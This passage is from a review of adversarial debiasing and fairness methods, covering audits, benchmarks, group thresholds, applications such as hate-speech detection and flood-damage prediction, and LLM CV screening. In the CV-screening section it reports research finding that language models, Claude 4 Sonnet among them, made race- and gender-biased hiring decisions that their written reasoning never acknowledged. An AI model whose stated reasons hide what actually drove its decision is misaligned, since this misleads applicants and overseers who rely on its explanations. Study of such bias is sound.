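Biased labels make the test within labels unreliable, just as they do equalised odds. In the example where managers wrongly rejected 200 qualified women, a probe would detect conditional leakage even in a representation that correctly identified every qualified applicant. The ceiling of 0.6 has the same flaw because it counts what the managers' decisions reveal about sex as unavoidable. Men and women were equally qualified, so the true outcomes would reveal nothing about sex.

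### What an auditor would need to check

An auditor who wants to know more than whether one adversary failed would need several tests.

1. Train new probes of several kinds, including nonlinear ones, on people whose records played no part in fitting the encoder or the eraser. Report their scores next to the ceiling that the label alone sets.
2. Repeat this among people with the same label, and let the probe see the label. Report each label separately, with the number of people in the smallest group, because an average can hide a label for which the probe does well.
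3. Test use separately from encoding. If it is possible to change the attribute in the input, along with everything that depends on it, do so and see whether the prediction moves. Otherwise calculate the spuriousness score, or retrain the model with the attribute encoded more and less strongly, as Brown and colleagues did, and see whether the gap between groups follows.
4. Run the debiasing method on a model that does not use the attribute. Kumar and colleagues recommend this as a basic check, since a sound method should not make such a model start using it.
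5. Obtain independently assessed labels for a sample of people, and repeat the tests within labels and the spuriousness score on them. Both treat the recorded label as correct, so neither can detect a manager's bias from the manager's own records.

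## Whether debiased models make fairer decisions

Applicants see only a model's decisions, not how it represents them. Several large studies have therefore compared debiasing methods by the decisions the resulting models make, measuring both accuracy and the gaps between groups.

### Adversarial debiasing against other methods

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments for *FFB* on 14 datasets of tables and photographs, partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Published accuracies on the Adult census data, for example, differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers.

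The benchmark included two adversarial methods, one whose adversary receives the model's predictions and Madras and colleagues' LAFTR, whose adversary receives the representation. With most methods in the benchmark, giving more weight to fairness produced a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. With the adversary that receives predictions, the results were scattered and showed no clear trade-off, and changing the weight did not reliably control them. LAFTR's gaps fluctuated less during training than those of any other fairness method. A penalty based on HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence that Obliviator also uses, gave the best overall balance of fairness and accuracy, although it did less well on photographs.

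Some popular datasets contain little bias to remove. On one employment dataset, the selection rates for men and women differed by 0.6 percentage points in a model trained without debiasing, so a small gap after debiasing would be weak evidence that the method worked.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared LAFTR and a dozen other methods on seven image datasets. They tuned ordinary training as carefully as the debiasing methods, then checked whether each method improved or reduced the model's performance for each group. LAFTR improved performance for both groups on three datasets and reduced it for both on one. On the other three, it improved performance for the group that already had better results and reduced it for the other group. Few of the methods reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training.

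LAFTR harmed both groups on the dataset of skin-lesion images, where age was the protected attribute. It brought the rates at which the model predicted cancer in younger and older patients closer together and improved the model's equalised-odds score. But the model became worse at ranking malignant lesions above harmless ones in both age groups, which the two fairness scores did not show. For the group it served less well, the AUROC fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

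The most dependable method was randomly altering the training pictures, for example by rotating them, though it wasn't designed for fairness. It left neither group worse off on any of the seven datasets. The performance gap still widened on five of them, by less than a point each time, because the group that was already ahead gained more.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

A simpler approach keeps training the same and sets a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and as a result approves 80% of the men who would repay but only 65% of the women who would. The lender can lower the women's cut-off until it approves 80% of them too, which satisfies equal opportunity. Meeting equalised odds exactly may also require deciding some cases at random.

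Hardt and colleagues proposed using thresholds to equalise error rates between groups in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on this method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested those claims with 11,000 models on six tabular datasets. They identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared a method that equalised error rates only roughly with thresholds that equalised them exactly, which reduces accuracy more. They also used different underlying models for the two approaches, so a new method could appear better only because its model produced better scores.

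Their remedy for the second flaw was "unprocessing", which means taking a model trained for fairness and choosing the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. On each dataset, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to reach different levels of equalised odds. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

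Cruz and Hardt did not test adversarial debiasing, but an earlier theorem by Hardt and colleagues makes it unlikely that an adversary would have done much better on such data. The theorem shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best that any method can do for equalised odds. Scores from images and text, which Cruz and Hardt did not study, may be further from the best possible estimates.

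All three comparisons treat the recorded labels as correct, so a method that corrected a manager's mistakes would score lower for doing so. Han, Chi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work look for ways to measure unbiased accuracy.

### Three applications

An early application to hate speech detection dealt with biased labels. Annotators tend to mark tweets in African American English as offensive too readily, and classifiers trained on their labels learn to do the same. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier against an adversary trained to detect the dialect. The classifier wrongly flagged far fewer tweets in African American English, and its overall performance barely changed, although that performance was measured against labels from the same kind of annotator.

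Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, used about 20,800 photographs of people doing 200 activities. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for named concepts, such as "a stove", then predicts the activity from those scores. They measured unfairness as bias amplification, which is the difference between how well someone could guess a person's gender from the predicted activity and how well they could guess it from the true activity label. Before making this comparison, they randomly corrupted the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions.

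| | Accuracy, no adversary | Accuracy, with adversary | Bias amplification, no adversary | Bias amplification, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 42.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Concept model with few connections | 41.5% | 40.1% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Concept model using only the strongest concepts | 43.4% | 42.7% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

The adversary reduced bias amplification by between 16% and 20% in each model and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The main reported reduction of 28% compares the last model after debiasing with the ordinary network before debiasing, so part of it comes from the change of model. Tong and colleagues also tried deleting the concepts most closely linked to gender and retraining, but this did not help, probably because the model inferred gender from the remaining concepts.

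In the third case, the choice of protected attribute matters a great deal. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, predicted the economic damage from Bangladesh's 2022 floods in 87 subdistricts, so that aid would follow need instead of past allocation patterns. They trained the adversary to predict which of 11 districts each subdistrict belonged to. The largest difference between districts' average predictions fell by 41.6%, from $6.5 million to $3.8 million. The model explained 78.4% of the variation in damage, down from 81.1%.

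But the floods really did more damage in some districts than in others. In Sunamganj, which suffered the highest losses, 94% of the land was under water. Making predictions for Sunamganj more like those for drier districts could send aid away from the people who need it most. Yesmin and Akter report that predictions for Sunamganj became more accurate, but they tested on only 17 subdistricts, and their regional figures conflict. In one part of the paper, the errors in the two main regions are equal after debiasing, while in another they still differ by $0.67 million. The model also learned from assessed damage rather than past aid decisions, so its labels did not contain the unfair allocations the project set out to correct.

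### Language models that screen job applicants

Many employers now use large language models to screen CVs. Adversarial debiasing is still used in smaller classifiers built on a language model's representations, such as Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's CV-scoring model. Applying it to a large model itself would mean retraining billions of weights on data labelled by race or sex. Recent hiring studies have mostly tried to reduce bias without this retraining, by telling the model not to discriminate or by editing its internal activations as it runs.

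Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, together with an instruction not to discriminate. In simple tests, the instruction nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's race or gender changed, and never mentioned either as a reason.

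The internal edit is a relative of the linear erasure methods. For each layer of the network, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the rescaled difference as a direction, u. They did the same for gender. The edit moves every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

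Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the two averages are at 4 and 2, every activation moves to 3, whatever name is on the CV.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others. The directions came from artificial texts but also worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but did not generalize well to differently worded prompts.

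These experiments directly test whether a model uses race or gender, which a probe cannot do. They don't show that the edited models choose better employees, since nobody knows how the candidates would have performed. The edit also leaves the rest of the CV as it was, so if past discrimination kept a woman from being promoted, her CV still lacks that promotion.

A language model may not favour the same groups that historical decisions did. In a well-known American experiment, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 language models with 24,024 paired applications each and found that the direction of bias had reversed between generations of models. Only one model favoured white-sounding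 names, and it also favoured men. The wording of the task may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, notes that most research finds a preference for women, but that ChatGPT has also reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when judging candidates.

Internal directions other than race and gender also affect a model's hiring decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) computed a direction for expertise by comparing a model's activations on CVs that suited a job with those on CVs that did not. Pushing activations along an expertise direction noticeably changed hiring rates in every model tested. If a name affects the model's assessment of a candidate's expertise, an engineer who edits only the race direction needs to check that the edit also removed this effect.

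Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, described in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 528 people screened CVs with the help of simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others, and followed the systems' recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Equal outcomes through unequal treatment

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model. Adversarial debiasing is one of these methods whenever the attribute is not an input, although they tested a different one, which limits the correlation between the attribute and the model's output. They argue that a model without sex as an input has to close the gap in its decisions between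 men and women by using features that correlate with sex.

They illustrate this with artificial hiring records. Women have 5 years of experience on average and men 11, and the employer has always hired on experience alone. The records also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job, but women tend to have longer hair. The debiased model nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected for having too little experience.

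The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, where the other features gave only weak clues to sex. The university had judged almost equal shares of men and women to be good enough, so Lipton and colleagues planted a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. They then trained a model on these labels with and without debiasing. In the half of the data kept for testing, debiasing turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including 5 for women whose other features looked typical of men. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose other features looked typical of women.

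Separate cut-offs for men and women avoid this. If a university accepts a fixed share of each sex, it makes the fewest errors by choosing the applicants of that sex who are most likely to have a positive label. A model that accepts the same shares but different people makes more errors, because it replaces some of those applicants with others of the same sex who are less likely to have a positive label. In the admissions data, the ordinary model accepted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. Debiasing could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to about 100%, with accuracy less than 1% below that of the debiased model.

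But separate cut-offs openly treat people differently by sex. American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including through proxies, and disparate impact is unjustified harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. A method that hides race or sex from the finished model appears to avoid that problem. It also seems to fit *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who had passed, but it left employers room to design a fairer test in advance.

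Lipton and colleagues doubt that hiding the attribute should make a legal difference. If the other features reveal sex completely, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and apply any rule that a model with direct access could. They also point out that such methods create a bad incentive, because developers can improve the results by collecting more features that reveal sex and have nothing to do with merit. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that the method may amplify the injustice it was meant to reduce once people respond to these incentives.

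Adversarial debiasing seems to share the problem, since it made predictions less consistent in Yurochkin and colleagues' husband-and-wife test.

One good argument for these methods is that separate cut-offs require every applicant's sex or race at the moment of decision, which an employer may not have or may not be allowed to use. The objection also applies most strongly to demographic parity. In the hair-length example, past hiring depended only on experience, so an adversary trained for equalised odds would have penalised the original model little.

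The proof in favour of cut-offs also uses the recorded label as its measure of merit. That did little harm in the admissions experiment, because the planted errors affected admitted women at random and did not systematically change which women looked strongest. But if managers had always rejected women with career breaks, a model trained on their decisions would rank those women last. A lower cut-off for women would then reach them last, and an adversary does not solve this problem either.

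### Debiasing without the protected attribute

Adversarial debiasing needs the protected attribute for at least some of the training records, though Beutel and colleagues found that a small balanced sample may be enough. Many organisations lack even this. They may never have asked people their race, and privacy or anti-discrimination law may stop them from collecting it. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes.

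In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted whether answers on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, were helpful. They used the short descriptions that users write about themselves instead of labels for country or gender. Their method finds the 50 directions in an answer's representation that covary most with its author's description, and deletes them.

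On Stack Overflow, the site for programmers, this method reduced the measured gap between countries from 11.5 points to 2.0. A similar eraser that used the country labels reduced it only to 3.4. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% with the first method and to 66.8% with the eraser that used labels, which deleted fewer directions. The first method was less successful in other tests. On the site about the English language, it reduced the gap between more and less active users from 9.6 points to 6.5, while the eraser with labels reduced it to 3.6. On Stack Overflow, a negligible gender gap of 0.3 points grew to 1.5.

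In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use other labelled features in place of protected attributes. Their models classify photographs of faces, for example as attractive or not. The method finds the features, such as a big nose, across which the model's accuracy is most uneven, because some of them may be related to sex or age. It then trains the network to keep every combination of label and feature in its own cluster. They report a significant reduction in bias across gender and age groups, but the method depends on these features being correlated with the protected attributes, which a developer without data on those attributes cannot check.

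Majumdar and colleagues describe two older methods that concentrate on the cases a model gets wrong. Adversarially reweighted learning uses an adversary to find regions of the data with many errors and gives them more weight in training. Learning from Failure trains one network to exaggerate the bias and a second to focus on examples that contradict the first. Both methods could make bias worse when the labels themselves are biased. If managers wrongly rejected qualified women, rating those women highly would count as an error, and giving such errors more weight would teach the model to copy the managers.

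Both 2026 studies still used labels for the protected attributes to measure their results. An employer without these labels could apply either method but could not tell whether it had worked.
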